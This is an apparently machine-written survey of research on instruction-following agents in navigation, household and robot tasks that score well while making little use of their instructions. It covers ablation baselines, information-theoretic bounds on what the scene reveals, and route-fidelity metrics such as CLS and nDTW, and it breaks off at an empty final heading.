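# Agents that succeed while ignoring their instructions: evidence from navigation, household and robot tasks

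## What it means for an agent to ignore its instruction

An instruction-following agent is a program that acts on a request in ordinary language. Its environment may be a simulated house where it follows a written route, a grid of coloured shapes, or a real table with a robot arm. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly found that such agents can score well while making little or no use of the request. The scene, the agent's own habits of movement, or some regularity in the test is often enough to identify the task.

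At every step the agent receives an observation *o*, usually one or more camera images, along with an instruction ℓ, and chooses an action *a*. Its policy, written π(*a* | *o*, ℓ), gives the probability of each action for that observation and instruction. In practice the policy is a neural network. It can learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of the tasks done properly, by predicting the demonstrator's next action, or from reward, by trying out actions and reinforcing those that lead to success. Many recent robot policies learn from demonstrations and are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which adapt a network already trained on images and text to output movements. Some agents get further inputs. *Shifting the Baseline* (Thomason, Gordon and Bisk, 2018) examined navigation agents that also received their own previous action. From that alone, an agent can learn rules such as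 never turning left immediately after turning right.

An agent ignores its instruction in a scene when a change of instruction leaves its behaviour as it was. Formally,

π(*a* | *o*, ℓ) = π(*a* | *o*, ℓ′)

for every action *a* and every two instructions ℓ and ℓ′ that an agent could carry out in *o*. The restriction to feasible instructions matters, because nobody can say what obedience would look like if the request is for a lamp and the room has none. Ignoring also comes in degrees, and instruction dependence is the name used here for how much the actions change when only the instruction does.

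For agents that learn from reward, *InfoBot* (2019) expresses the same property as the mutual information between goal and action given the state, which is the number of bits an observer who already sees the state would learn about the goal from the action. The method penalizes the policy for using goal information, so the agent falls back on a "default" behaviour wherever that information would not improve reward enough to offset the penalty. An agent that ignores its goal scores zero on this measure, but so does a perfectly obedient agent that is only ever given one goal per state. Measuring instruction dependence therefore requires giving several instructions in the same scene.

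### Redundant, unused and misused instructions

An instruction can be redundant in the data. If every recording that shows a certain drawer is labeled "open the drawer", the label adds no information to the images. This redundancy is a property of the recordings, regardless of what an agent later learns from them.

Testing whether a trained agent responds to its instruction requires pairing a scene with an instruction that did not go with it in training. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned a VLA called π0 on two sets of real-robot recordings. One set combined camera viewpoint A with instruction C, and the other combined viewpoint B with instruction D. When they then gave instruction D from viewpoint A, the robot carried out C, because it had learned to choose its task by the camera angle. In simulation, they asked three other policies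 to put a spoon on a towel, and all three went to pick up a coke can, a task from a different part of the training data. This result is more striking than the viewpoint experiment but is weaker evidence, since a single instruction in a single scene gives no comparison. Both are scene shortcuts, in which the agent does whatever task the scene went with in training. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes how policies with this fault usually have high success in familiar conditions but fail in unfamiliar ones, where they choose a task by irrelevant cues.

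An agent can also respond to its instruction and get it wrong. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes robot policies in which the instruction calls up a familiar trajectory or location from the demonstrations, and vision only adjusts the execution. When asked for the cup, such a robot reaches for the place where the cup used to stand, and it reaches somewhere else if asked for the plate. Its instruction dependence is high, so it does not ignore its instruction in the sense defined above, but it has not linked the word to the object. This fault is an instruction shortcut, and the remedy for a scene shortcut, which is to make the policy depend more on the words, could well make it worse.

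### How much the scene gives away

Information theory puts a number on redundancy. The entropy H(ℓ | *v*) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the instruction once somebody has seen the image *v*. The mutual information I(ℓ; *a* | *v*) is the amount by which knowing the instruction helps to predict the demonstrator's action, again for somebody who has seen the image. It is symmetrical: the instruction tells an observer exactly as much about the action as the action tells about the instruction. Hence

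I(ℓ; *a* | *v*) = H(ℓ | *v*) − H(ℓ | *v*, *a*) ≤ H(ℓ | *v*).

The inequality holds because the subtracted term, the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing both the image and the action, cannot be negative. The instruction can therefore reduce uncertainty about the action by at most the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image alone. If the image already determines the instruction, the instruction adds no information about the action.

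*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows how this affects training. A policy that learns from demonstrations minimises a loss, the average negative log-probability it assigns to the demonstrator's actions. The lowest possible loss is H(*a* | *v*, ℓ) for a policy that uses both vision and the instruction, and H(*a* | *v*) for one that uses vision alone. The gap between them is exactly I(ℓ; *a* | *v*), which is at most H(ℓ | *v*). So when H(ℓ | *v*) is small, the best vision-only policy does almost as well as the best policy that also uses the instruction. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same bound and builds a training objective on it.

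Suppose each of ten kitchens always comes with its own task, such as "open the drawer" in one and "lift the kettle" in another. The image then determines the instruction, so the bound is 0 bits and an agent that never receives an instruction can score 100%. If all ten tasks instead occur equally often in one kitchen, the image leaves log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of uncertainty about the instruction. A vision-only agent that gets one attempt per episode can then do no better than guess the task, which gives 10%. The success rates that Lian and colleagues measured on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, fall into much the same two groups.

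The two datasets contain the same ten instructions in the same proportions, so counting the different instructions or measuring how evenly they are spread would not distinguish the datasets. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) likewise argued that, for questions about images, evening out the answers over the whole dataset does not help, because the answers to the same question have to vary.

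Xu and colleagues attribute the small H(ℓ | *v*) of robot data to an imbalance between the many frames in a recording and its single instruction. The imbalance cannot be the whole explanation, since the ten-task kitchen has it too. H(ℓ | *v*) also depends on how often recordings with different instructions contain frames that look alike, and Xu and colleagues assume that they rarely do. Such frames may be few even in the ten-task kitchen. Suppose a recording has 100 frames and the arm is visibly heading for one object after the fifth. The instruction then provides at most 3.32 bits of information in each of the first five frames and none in the other 95, an average of at most about 0.17 bits per frame. A vision-only policy would have only a slightly higher training loss than one that uses the instruction, but would fail nine times out of ten, so a low training loss is poor evidence that a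 policy has learned to use its instruction.

The clue can also be something irrelevant to the task, such as the viewpoint in the π0 experiment. Xing and colleagues calculate how strongly such a feature is associated with the task when a dataset consists of two equally large parts that share neither viewpoints nor instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association is 4 / (*C* + 4), where *C* is the sum, over both parts, of the entropies in bits of the viewpoints and of the instructions. If each part has one viewpoint and one instruction, *C* is 0 and the association is 1. If each part has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common instructions, combined independently, *C* is 8 and the association falls to a third.

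The demonstrations do not determine what a trained policy does with a new pairing of scene and instruction. In the ten kitchens with one task each, a policy that uses every word of the instruction and one that uses none can reach the same loss on the recordings. Xu and colleagues argue that training drifts towards the vision-only policy because it is simpler. That is plausible for a network trained from scratch, but less obviously so for one that has already learned the meaning of words like "kettle". In either case, only an experiment on the trained policy can show whether it uses the instruction.

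### Three tests

The experiments come from older work on tasks with two inputs, where models turned out to need only one. On a well-known set of questions about images, Goyal and colleagues found that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" was correct 87% of the time, and that a model given no image scored 48% overall, against 60% for the best full model. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) tested the task of judging whether one sentence (the premise) supports another (the hypothesis). A model trained on the hypothesis alone beat always giving the most common answer on six of ten datasets, with 69% against 34% on the largest. Newer models show the same problem. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that four leading models, among them GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept on average 70–80% of their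 accuracy on six image and video benchmarks without the images.

Poliak's method applies directly to agents. The experimenter retrains the agent without the instruction and measures how well it does. Thomason and colleagues replaced the missing input with a vector of zeros, which kept the architecture and the number of parameters the same, and trained the network from scratch. The result is a single-modality baseline. A high score shows that an agent can pass the test without the instruction, but nothing about the agent that did receive instructions, because that is a different network with different training.

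Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, found that a model that could have ignored the context mostly did not. They took inference examples that a model could get right from one part of the input, and rewrote the other part by hand so that the correct answer changed. A model trained on the same flawed data, but with the full input, gave the new answer in 75–90% of cases for seven of the eight kinds of change, and in 42% for the other. The robot in Xing's viewpoint experiment did rely on its shortcut, so the same kind of flaw in the data can lead to either result.

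A low score for the retrained agent doesn't prove that the test requires understanding the instruction either. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a dataset in which each example had two sentences, each containing a code word, and only the two code words together revealed the answer. Models that saw one sentence scored no better than chance, while a model that saw both could score perfectly without understanding either. They also found a naturally occurring case, in which giving a hypothesis-only model a single noun from the premise raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, although the noun would not have helped a human reader. The equivalent for an agent is a test in which it needs only one word of the instruction.

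A quicker method, which does test the right network, is to keep the trained agent and blank its instruction at test time. But the network has probably never seen an empty instruction, so if it fails, the cause may be the missing information or the unfamiliar input, as Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. Success is ambiguous too, because an agent that does a task without an instruction might still follow a different instruction if given one. A person who finds a sink full of dishes may wash them without being asked, but would still have fetched a towel if asked to. The way an input is removed also matters. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did markedly worse without images when they told it to guess than when they asked the question as though the image were there.

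The most direct test replaces the instruction with a different one. Elazar and colleagues ran this kind of test on pairs of texts and on questions about images. They replaced one part of the input with the same part of another randomly chosen example and counted how often the model changed its answer. How much models relied on a single part depended mainly on the dataset. GPT-3, now an old model, became less sensitive to the swap but more accurate as its prompt included more worked examples. For an agent, the new instruction has to be counterfactual, meaning that its task is feasible in the scene but was never paired with that scene in training. An agent that still does the old task is following the scene, while one that does the new task has followed the instruction, at least this time. An agent may also do neither and reach for the place where the new object stood in training. Elazar's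 measure counts only changes in behaviour, so it would score that last agent as fully sensitive to its instruction. The experimenter therefore has to record what the agent did as well as whether its behaviour changed.

### Why this bears on combining words

Researchers often want to know whether instruction-following agents can combine known words in new ways. The standard experiment leaves some combinations out of training. For example, an agent trains on red squares and yellow circles, then is asked for a yellow square. Success suggests that it combined "yellow" and "square" only if it could have chosen something else. If the yellow square is the only object within reach, an agent given no instruction will also succeed, and the score measures the layout of the scene. Failure doesn't necessarily show that an agent can't combine words, since it may never have learned to use them at all.

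An agent can pass the replacement test with familiar instructions without combining the meanings of their words. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, conclude from several benchmark studies that most VLAs treat an instruction as a task identifier, so the sentence as a whole selects a task without describing it to the robot. Such a robot switches correctly between tasks when it knows the sentences, but its success rate collapses on new objects and new combinations. To support a claim that an agent combines words, a test has to change the instruction while the scene stays fixed, use combinations the agent has not met, and include distractors that share some of the words, such as a yellow circle and a red square beside the yellow square.

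## 2018–2020: Navigation agents trained without one of their inputs

Much of the early evidence that agents can succeed without their instructions comes from navigation, and most of that from one benchmark, Room-to-Room. Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, built it from 10,800 panoramic photographs taken inside 90 buildings. Each photograph marks a viewpoint, and a graph links viewpoints that a person could walk between. The agent starts at one viewpoint with an instruction, such as to climb the stairs, turn right, pass the bathroom and stop by the bed. Instructions average 29 words. The agent can turn or tilt its camera by 30 degrees, jump forward to a neighbouring viewpoint about two metres away, or stop. An episode counts as a success if the agent stops less than 3 metres from the goal, whatever route it took; measures of the route came later.

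The routes are similar. Anderson and colleagues picked pairs of places, mostly in different rooms, found the shortest path between them, and kept only paths at least 5 metres long with four to six moves. Their random baseline exploits this similarity. It turns to a random heading and makes five forward moves, turning right whenever it cannot go forward. With no images and no instruction, it succeeded in 16.3% of episodes in houses absent from the training data. On a separate test set it succeeded in 13.2%, compared with 86.4% for people. A trained network can learn subtler strategies than going forward five times, so an agent that beats this baseline hasn't necessarily used its instruction.

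### Zeros in place of an input

Thomason and colleagues retrained Anderson's agent, a recurrent network that carries a memory from step to step, with zeros in place of the images, the instruction or both. Every version still received the agent's previous action and a list of the actions currently available. The list can show, for instance, that the agent is facing a wall, so even a version without images received some information about its surroundings.

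They trained each version in two ways that Anderson and colleagues had already compared. Under teacher forcing, the agent learns to predict the next correct action, but it moves along the correct route whatever it predicts, so it never leaves that route during training. Under student forcing, the agent samples each move from its own predictions, so it often strays. It learns to predict the first step of the shortest path to the goal from wherever it is.

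The success rates on Room-to-Room, in per cent, were as follows.

| Agent | Teacher forcing, familiar houses | Teacher forcing, new houses | Student forcing, familiar houses | Student forcing, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 27.1 | 19.6 | 38.6 | 21.8 |
| Instruction and previous action, no images | 23.0 | 22.1 | 15.4 | 13.9 |
| Images and previous action, no instruction | 21.2 | 16.6 | 30.6 | 13.3 |
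| Previous action only | 18.5 | 17.1 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Random baseline (no training) | 15.9 | 16.3 | 15.9 | 16.3 |

Under teacher forcing, the agent without images did best in new houses. An agent given images but no instruction did no better than one given only its own last move. The new-house set has 2,349 instructions, three for each path, so each score has a sampling error of roughly one point, and differences of two or three points may be partly luck. But all five scores were within six points of one another and far below human performance, and the full agent gained little from having both images and instructions.

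The previous action helps predict the next one because the demonstrations are shortest paths, which almost never turn left immediately after turning right. Thomason and colleagues counted how often each action followed another in the training routes and found that a few sequences were strongly favoured. An agent can learn to avoid the rare sequences and to go forward about as many times as the average route does. The routes vary so little in length that this was enough to score 17.1%.

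Under student forcing, the full agent leads again in new houses, with 21.8% against 13.9% without images and 13.3% without the instruction. Thomason and colleagues suggest that more exploration and more training helped the full network to match words with images. That may be true, but most of the reversal comes from the agents with missing inputs getting worse. The full agent gained only 2.2 points from the change of method, while the agent without images lost 8.2. The agent given only its last action fell to 3.2%, probably because the right move off the route depends on where the agent is, and its last action is a poor guide to that.

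Both agents with a single main input scored below the random baseline, so their scores are a poor estimate of what an agent could do with that input. A fairer comparison uses the better training method for each agent, which gives 22.1% without images and 21.8% with all inputs. The result also depends on the architecture. In *Multimodal Attention Networks for Low-Level Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Landi, Baraldi and colleagues (2019) tested a text-only version of a different network, which succeeded in 4% of episodes in new houses, against 39% for the full network. They concluded that an agent without images can succeed only when the instruction mentions no objects or visual properties, which is very rare in this dataset. In Thomason's experiment, a text-only agent reached 22.1%, which contradicts this conclusion because the agent must have followed many instructions that do mention objects.

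In familiar houses, the student-forced agent without an instruction reached 30.6%, about four fifths of the full agent's 38.6%. It had seen other routes through the same houses, so it could have used viewpoints it recognised to predict where routes from there usually led.

Thomason and colleagues ran the same ablations on two simulated environments. In the first, a question mentioned a fridge, a garbage can or a microwave, and the agent had to approach that object. In familiar rooms, the full agent succeeded 77.7% of the time, the agent without the question 35.6%, and the agent without images 4.0%. An agent that always reached one of three equally likely targets, chosen at random, would score about 33%. The question helped a lot here because each room had several targets. In the second environment, the agent started 30 actions away from the object a question was about and had to walk up to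 it. It finished on average 4.17 metres from the object with the question and 4.11 metres without it, so the question did not help it navigate.

### Images that helped only in familiar houses

Hu, Fried and colleagues (2019), in *Are You Looking?*, removed the images from two stronger Room-to-Room agents, Speaker-Follower and Self-Monitoring. Both choose directly among neighbouring viewpoints, so their input includes the available directions even without images. In new houses, Speaker-Follower had a higher success rate without images than with them, at 31.7% against 29.0% under student forcing and 35.2% against 29.0% under teacher forcing. Removing images lowered Self-Monitoring's success rate by less than a percentage point under either method, and its student-forced version still reached 39.7%. Images helped far more in familiar houses, where with student forcing they raised Speaker-Follower's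 success rate from 29.7% to 53.3% and Self-Monitoring's from 36.1% to 62.8%.

Hu and colleagues attribute the success of the agents without images to the shape of the routes. If the instruction is to turn left at the couch, and the graph allows a left turn in only one place, the agent needs the word "left" but not the word "couch". These agents relied on their instructions because they had little other information, but they needed only some of the words and could ignore descriptions of what the building looks like.

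The researchers attributed the harm done by images in new houses to overfitting. The training set has only 61 buildings, so a network can learn what one particular staircase looks like without learning to recognise staircases. To test this, they ran an object detector on the photographs and gave the agents the names and positions of the detected objects. With these labels added to the image features, Speaker-Follower rose to 39.8% in new houses, above its 35.2% without images. Self-Monitoring improved by only about a point, and only when the labels replaced the image features, so overfitting to appearance explains Speaker-Follower's trouble better than Self-Monitoring's.

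### Conversations and free movement

In *Vision-and-Dialog Navigation*, Thomason, Murray and colleagues (2019) used the same kind of photographed buildings but replaced the route description with a hint (for example, that the goal room contains a plant) and a conversation in which one person asks another for directions. They scored an agent by how many metres closer to the goal it got. In familiar houses, an agent with images but no words got 5.72 metres closer and the full agent 5.92, a difference that was not statistically significant. An agent with the words but no images got 1.58 metres closer.

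The starting points help to explain this. Each search began as far as possible from the rooms that contained the object, so many searches in a house started from the same remote basement, roof or lawn. An agent that had trained in the house could learn where people usually went from there. That knowledge was useless in the new houses of the test set, where the full agent gained 2.35 metres, compared with 1.74 without words and 1.40 without images. An agent following the shortest path would have gained 9.76 metres.

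The graph itself also gave agents information they did not have to work out. *Beyond the Nav-Graph* (Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues, 2020) moved the Room-to-Room instructions into 3D models of the same buildings. In this version, called VLN-CE, the agent moves forward 25 centimetres or turns 15 degrees at a time, and it can get stuck on furniture. An average route takes about 56 actions, compared with four to six jumps on the graph. A hand-written agent that picks a random heading and walks forward succeeded in 3% of episodes in new houses, compared with 16.3% for the equivalent agent on the graph.

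Krantz and colleagues then trained a simple network with different inputs missing. The success rates in new houses were:

| Inputs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Colour images, depth images and instruction | 20% |
| No instruction | 17% |
| No colour images | 17% |
| No depth images | 4% |
| No images of either kind | 0% |

The agent without images, which did so well on the graph, fails completely here because nothing stops it from running into walls. The agent without colour images still has a depth image, which gives the distance to every surface, so its 17% shows only that it could do without colour and texture. The most relevant result is that a network that never received directions came within three points of one that did, even though free movement all but eliminated the success of hand-written rules. Krantz and colleagues infer that the routes kept their old regularities after the change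 to free movement, and that a network that can avoid obstacles can still exploit them. A better network with more elaborate training reached 32%, so higher scores were possible than the simple network achieved.

The regularities come from the choice of routes, so one response is to choose different routes. *Room-Across-Room* (2020), a larger dataset with 126,000 instructions in English, Hindi and Telugu, includes more paths specifically to counter known biases in earlier datasets.

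### Questions in place of instructions

In embodied question answering, the agent receives a question, such as what colour the car is, and must navigate to find the answer. Thomason and colleagues tested question answering separately from navigation by giving the model the last five images of the correct route. The full model answered 64.0% of questions correctly, compared with 48.8% without images and 44.2% without the question. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 19.8%.

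The answers in the dataset are unevenly distributed. For example, half of the bathtubs whose colour it asks about are grey. A model that isn't given the question can do almost as well by naming a colour or a room that stands out in the images. The same experiment gave very different results on another dataset, IQUAD, whose designers had rearranged the objects at random so that the same question had different answers in different scenes. The full model scored 88.3% in new rooms, while the models with one input scored 41.7% and 43.5%, about the level of guessing. Goyal and colleagues had recommended varying the answers in this way for questions about images, and the remedy worked here.

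A text-only model can also beat agents that move through the house. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues, 2018) tested a model that found each test question in the training set, or the most similar one if it wasn't there, and gave its most common answer. The model was right 48.5% of the time. The best navigating agent scored 53.6% when it started 10 steps from the object, but only 44.3% from 50 steps away. All but 6 of the 933 test questions also appeared in the training set, so the test could hardly measure how well an agent handled new combinations of rooms, objects and colours.

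### Whether the full agent takes the same shortcut

The researchers retrained the network for each missing input, so the ablation scores alone are not enough to determine how the full agent succeeds. Comparing them with the full agent's scores gives some clues.

Under student forcing, the full Speaker-Follower agent scored 24 points more than the version without images in familiar houses and almost 3 points less in new ones. It was using the images, since an agent that ignored them should have scored about the same as the version without them. But much of what it had learned from them did not carry over to other buildings.

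Agents with similar average success rates can also behave differently. The Self-Monitoring agents with and without images succeeded 40.5% and 39.7% of the time in new houses. When Hu and colleagues combined one of each by averaging the scores they gave each possible move, the success rate rose to 46.9%. Combining two agents with images gave only 43.5%, and combining two without images gave 41.0%. The two kinds of agent were evidently making different mistakes, which means the images had some effect on their choices.

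A recent experiment on question answering shows the same pattern. In *Answering Without Arriving*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model steer an agent through simulated houses towards a target and then answer multiple-choice questions about things along the correct route. The agent reached none of its 200 targets and travelled about a metre on average, yet it answered 45.5% of the questions correctly. The same model answered 45.4% correctly without images, and guessing would have given 33.0%. With images from the correct route it answered 57.4% correctly, so the route contained useful evidence that the agent failed to collect.

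The model gave quite different answers with and without the images the agent collected, even though its average scores in the two conditions were nearly identical, at 45.5% and 45.4%. On whether an object had disappeared from view by the end of the route, it scored 61.8% with the images and 36.3% without them. On whether an object was there at all, it scored 40.7% with them and 57.5% without. The text-only version also received the name of the room containing the target, which may account for part of the difference.

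The evidence about instructions is weaker. The simple VLN-CE network that received its instruction did only three points better than the one that didn't, and two kinds of agent could produce that result. One has learned the common patterns in the routes and hardly responds to the words. The other responds to the words but follows them badly, so it succeeds on some routes where the first would fail and fails on others. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to give the trained agent directions to a different place, which these ablations did not do. The text models that Srikanth and Rudinger tested in this way are a reason not to assume that the navigation agents ignored their instructions, but they are not evidence that the agents followed them.

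More recently, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) tested agents after training by altering their inputs. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* covers four agents built on pretrained vision-language models, with success rates of about 54% to 65% on VLN-CE, roughly twice that of Krantz's best agent. They blurred parts of the images, deleted words from the instructions or replaced them with their opposites, and measured how much the agents' next movements changed. All four agents responded to the current images, the instruction and their memory of earlier images, and none depended on a single input.

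However, a change in an agent's movement is not always the right change. Makowski and colleagues could check whether the agents responded to the right parts of the images, because they had marked by hand the regions that mattered for the next move at 200 decision points. Of the 10% of pixels that most influenced each agent's movements, between 42% and 55% lay inside the marked regions. The rest lay in parts that a person would have considered irrelevant. The researchers suspect that the agents learned to rely on these parts from accidental correlations in the training data.

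## 2019–2026: Reaching the goal versus following the described route

The success rates in the navigation ablations depend only on where the agent stops, and the reference paths in Room-to-Room are all shortest paths. An agent may guess the goal from the last few words of the instruction or from habits learned in training. If it then walks straight there, it gets full credit and usually follows the described route by accident.

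Success weighted by path length (SPL), a common stricter score, does not measure whether an agent followed the described route. It multiplies success by the shortest distance to the goal divided by the distance the agent walked, so an agent that obeys an instruction to take a detour loses points.

In *Stay on the Path*, Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues (2019) built routes on which following the instruction differs from going straight to the goal. Their dataset, Room-for-Room (R4R), joins pairs of Room-to-Room paths and their instructions where the first path ends within 3 metres of the start of the second. In new houses, R4R routes are on average 20.2 metres long, but the goal is on average only 10.1 metres from the start. Each half is still a shortest path, so an agent can exploit some of the old regularities there.

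### Two scores for the route

Jain and colleagues also proposed a new score, coverage weighted by length score (CLS). Let *R* be the reference path, *P* the agent's path, and d(*r*, *P*) the distance from a point *r* on the reference path to the nearest point the agent visited. Coverage is the average closeness of the agent to the reference points, with 3 metres as the unit of distance:

PC = (1 / |*R*|) Σ exp(−d(*r*, *P*) / 3), summed over the |*R*| points of the reference path.

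An agent that covers half the route should have walked about half its length, so the expected length is EPL = PC × length(*R*). The length score penalizes walking more or less than that:

LS = EPL / (EPL + |EPL − length(*P*)|), and CLS = PC × LS.

CLS takes no account of the order in which the agent visits places. Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, therefore adapted a method from speech processing. It pairs the points of the two paths in order, first with first and last with last. A point may have several partners, but the pairing may never go backwards. DTW(*R*, *P*) is the smallest total distance between partners that any such pairing achieves, and the normalised score is

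nDTW = exp(−DTW(*R*, *P*) / (3 |*R*|)).

A variant, SDTW, equals nDTW for successful episodes and zero for the rest.

Suppose four rooms, A, B, C and D, stand at the corners of a square corridor with sides of 6 metres. The instruction describes the 18-metre route from A through B and C to D, but the agent walks 6 metres directly from A to D. It succeeds and gets the maximum SPL of 1, while an agent that follows the route gets 6/18, or 0.33. The first agent misses B and C by 6 metres each, so its coverage is (1 + e⁻² + e⁻² + 1) / 4 = 0.57. The expected length is 10.2 metres, the length score is 10.2 / (10.2 + 4.2) = 0.71, and CLS is 0.40. For nDTW, the pairing with the smallest total distance, 12 metres, matches B with A and C with D, so the score is exp(−12/12) = 0.37. The agent that follows the route scores 1 on both CLS and nDTW.

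If the instruction describes the whole loop, from A back to A, an agent that walks it in the wrong direction still visits every point and walks the right distance. Its CLS is therefore a perfect 1, while its nDTW is exp(−24/15) = 0.20. Jain and colleagues noted that if the reference path contains no loop, no other path can get a perfect CLS, but some R4R routes return to their starting point.

Ilharco and colleagues compared the scores with human judgement. Nine people ranked simulated paths by which they would prefer a robot to take if they told it to take the reference path. Their rankings agreed better with nDTW than with CLS in 162 sets of paths, and worse in 46. The raters compared drawings of paths and saw no instructions, so the result supports nDTW as a measure of route similarity but doesn't show that a high-scoring agent used its instruction. On Room-to-Room, where the reference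 path is the direct one, an agent that simply heads for the goal scores well on both measures.

### Rewarding agents for the route

Jain and colleagues trained the same type of agent with two different rewards. The goal reward paid the agent for getting closer to the goal at each step and for stopping near it. The fidelity reward paid only at the end, for success plus the CLS of the whole path. They then tested the trained agents with the full instruction, with only its last five tokens (words or punctuation marks), and with none. The results in new R4R houses, in per cent, were:

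| Reward in training | Instruction at test time | Success rate | CLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Full | 28.6 | 20.4 |
| Goal | Last five tokens | 23.4 | 20.4 |
| Goal | None | 19.0 | 17.4 |
| Fidelity | Full | 26.1 | 34.6 |
| Fidelity | Last five tokens | 18.9 | 25.3 |
| Fidelity | None | 15.5 | 23.0 |
| Random walk | None | 13.8 | 22.3 |

The goal-rewarded agent followed the route equally badly with the full instruction and with only its last five tokens. Its success rate fell by a third without the instruction, though, so it was using the words to find the goal. Jain and colleagues' conclusion that the agent hardly relied on the instruction is therefore true only of its route. On Room-to-Room, removing the instruction cut the agent's success rate from 41.1% to 13.0%, and keeping only the last five tokens gave 22.2%. An empty instruction is unfamiliar input, which could have caused some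 of the loss, but Jain and colleagues got similar results with arbitrary instructions from other episodes.

Without its instruction, the fidelity-rewarded agent lost 11.6 points of CLS and the goal-rewarded agent lost 3, so the fidelity-rewarded agent's route depended more on the words. How much the fidelity reward improves route-following is less certain. The goal-rewarded agent's CLS was lower than that of a random walk, partly because it wandered for 32.5 metres on average. Ilharco and colleagues repeated the comparison in their own implementation, using a goal reward that also penalized failure and a fidelity reward based on nDTW. Their goal-rewarded agent reached a CLS of 33.4% and their fidelity-rewarded agent 35.4%, a gain of 2 points compared with the 14 that Jain's team found. The nDTW rose from 26.9% to 30.4%, and success hardly changed. Much of the gain in the first experiment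 therefore probably came from comparison with an unusually poor goal-rewarded agent.

*Sub-Instruction Aware Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2020) added modules to a navigation agent so that it handled an instruction one part at a time. On R4R, the modified agent followed the instruction more closely but reached the goal less often.

### Masking nouns and direction words

Route scores compare paths, so they cannot show which words an agent used. In *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2021) tested nine agents, all trained on normal instructions, on instructions with some words masked. In one condition they masked every noun, and in another the words "left", "right", "back", "front", "forward" and "stop". Masking also leaves less text to read, so they ran a control for each condition, masking the same number of words at random.

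They tested six agents indoors, on Room-to-Room and the English part of Room-Across-Room (RxR), which has longer and less direct routes. The other three followed directions through city streets in the Touchdown benchmark, where they completed only 12% to 16% of routes even with intact instructions. The table shows the change in each agent's success rate as a percentage of its normal rate.

| Benchmark | Nouns masked | Same number at random | Direction words masked | Same number at random |
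|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room-to-Room (4 agents) | −20 to −38 | −8 to −31 | −11 to −23 | −3 to −12 |
| RxR, English (2 agents) | −32 and −48 | −23 and −35 | −28 and −39 | −9 and −14 |
| Touchdown (3 agents) | −6 to −36 | −15 to −55 | −45 to −90 | −8 to −23 |

On the indoor benchmark Room-to-Room, masking nouns lowered each agent's success rate by 5 to 13 points more than masking random words did, and masking direction words lowered it by 8 to 12 points more. Direction words are little more than a third as common as nouns in these instructions, so each one had a larger effect. PREVALENT, the agent least affected by noun masking, still reached the goal in about 46% of episodes with every noun masked, compared with 57% with the full instructions.

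Outdoors, masking nouns did less harm than masking random words, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that these agents make poor use of object names. The control exaggerates the contrast, since some of the randomly chosen words were direction words, on which the outdoor agents depended heavily. Zhu and colleagues also conclude that the Touchdown agent built on a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, has some ability to count, because wrong numbers reduced its completed routes more than random masking did. This evidence is weaker, since the difference was only about eight routes in a thousand.

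The researchers tested whether agents linked nouns to things they saw by painting over the objects mentioned in the instruction while leaving its text intact. Success fell by 5% to 24%, only two to five points more than when they painted over the same number of other objects. They took this small difference as a reason to doubt that the agents match words to the right objects. But a bathroom is still recognisable with its sink painted over, so an agent that understood "sink" might still have succeeded.

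### Training on scrambled instructions

If agents pick out a few useful words, word order should matter little. Zhu, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested this during training in *Does VLN Pretraining Work with Nonsensical or Irrelevant Instructions?* Many navigation agents are pretrained on a large set of routes, most with machine-written instructions, then fine-tuned on routes described by people. The researchers corrupted the pretraining instructions in several ways, kept the fine-tuning normal, and tested the agents on normal instructions in new houses. The success rates of one such agent, HAMT, were as follows.

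| Pretraining instructions | Room-to-Room | RxR |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 57.8% | 51.4% |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 58.1% | 46.7% |
| All words shuffled | 55.9% | 41.3% |
| Taken at random from other routes | 51.8% | 45.4% |
| No pretraining at all | 45.8% | 34.7% |
| Empty | 27.2% | not reported |

On Room-to-Room, pretraining with instructions for the wrong routes kept half of the 12-point benefit. The researchers conclude that the number of routes an agent sees in pretraining matters more than the quality of the instructions. Pretraining with empty instructions clearly hurt performance, apparently because the part of the network that processes language never recovered.

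The agent learned from correct instructions during fine-tuning, so these results don't show that it ignored its instructions once trained. A more informative experiment shuffled all the words in both training stages. HAMT never saw a correctly ordered instruction in training, yet it succeeded in 50.0% of episodes when tested on normal ones. Shuffling makes "turn left, then right" indistinguishable from "turn right, then left", so an agent can complete many Room-to-Room routes without knowing which turn comes first. On RxR, which is more demanding, shuffling all the words in descriptions of the right routes did more harm than substituting readable descriptions of the wrong routes. Shuffling words only within sentences did slightly less harm than that substitution. Zhu, Singh and colleagues attribute the greater harm from shuffling on RxR to its longer routes and instructions.

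### Adding one sentence

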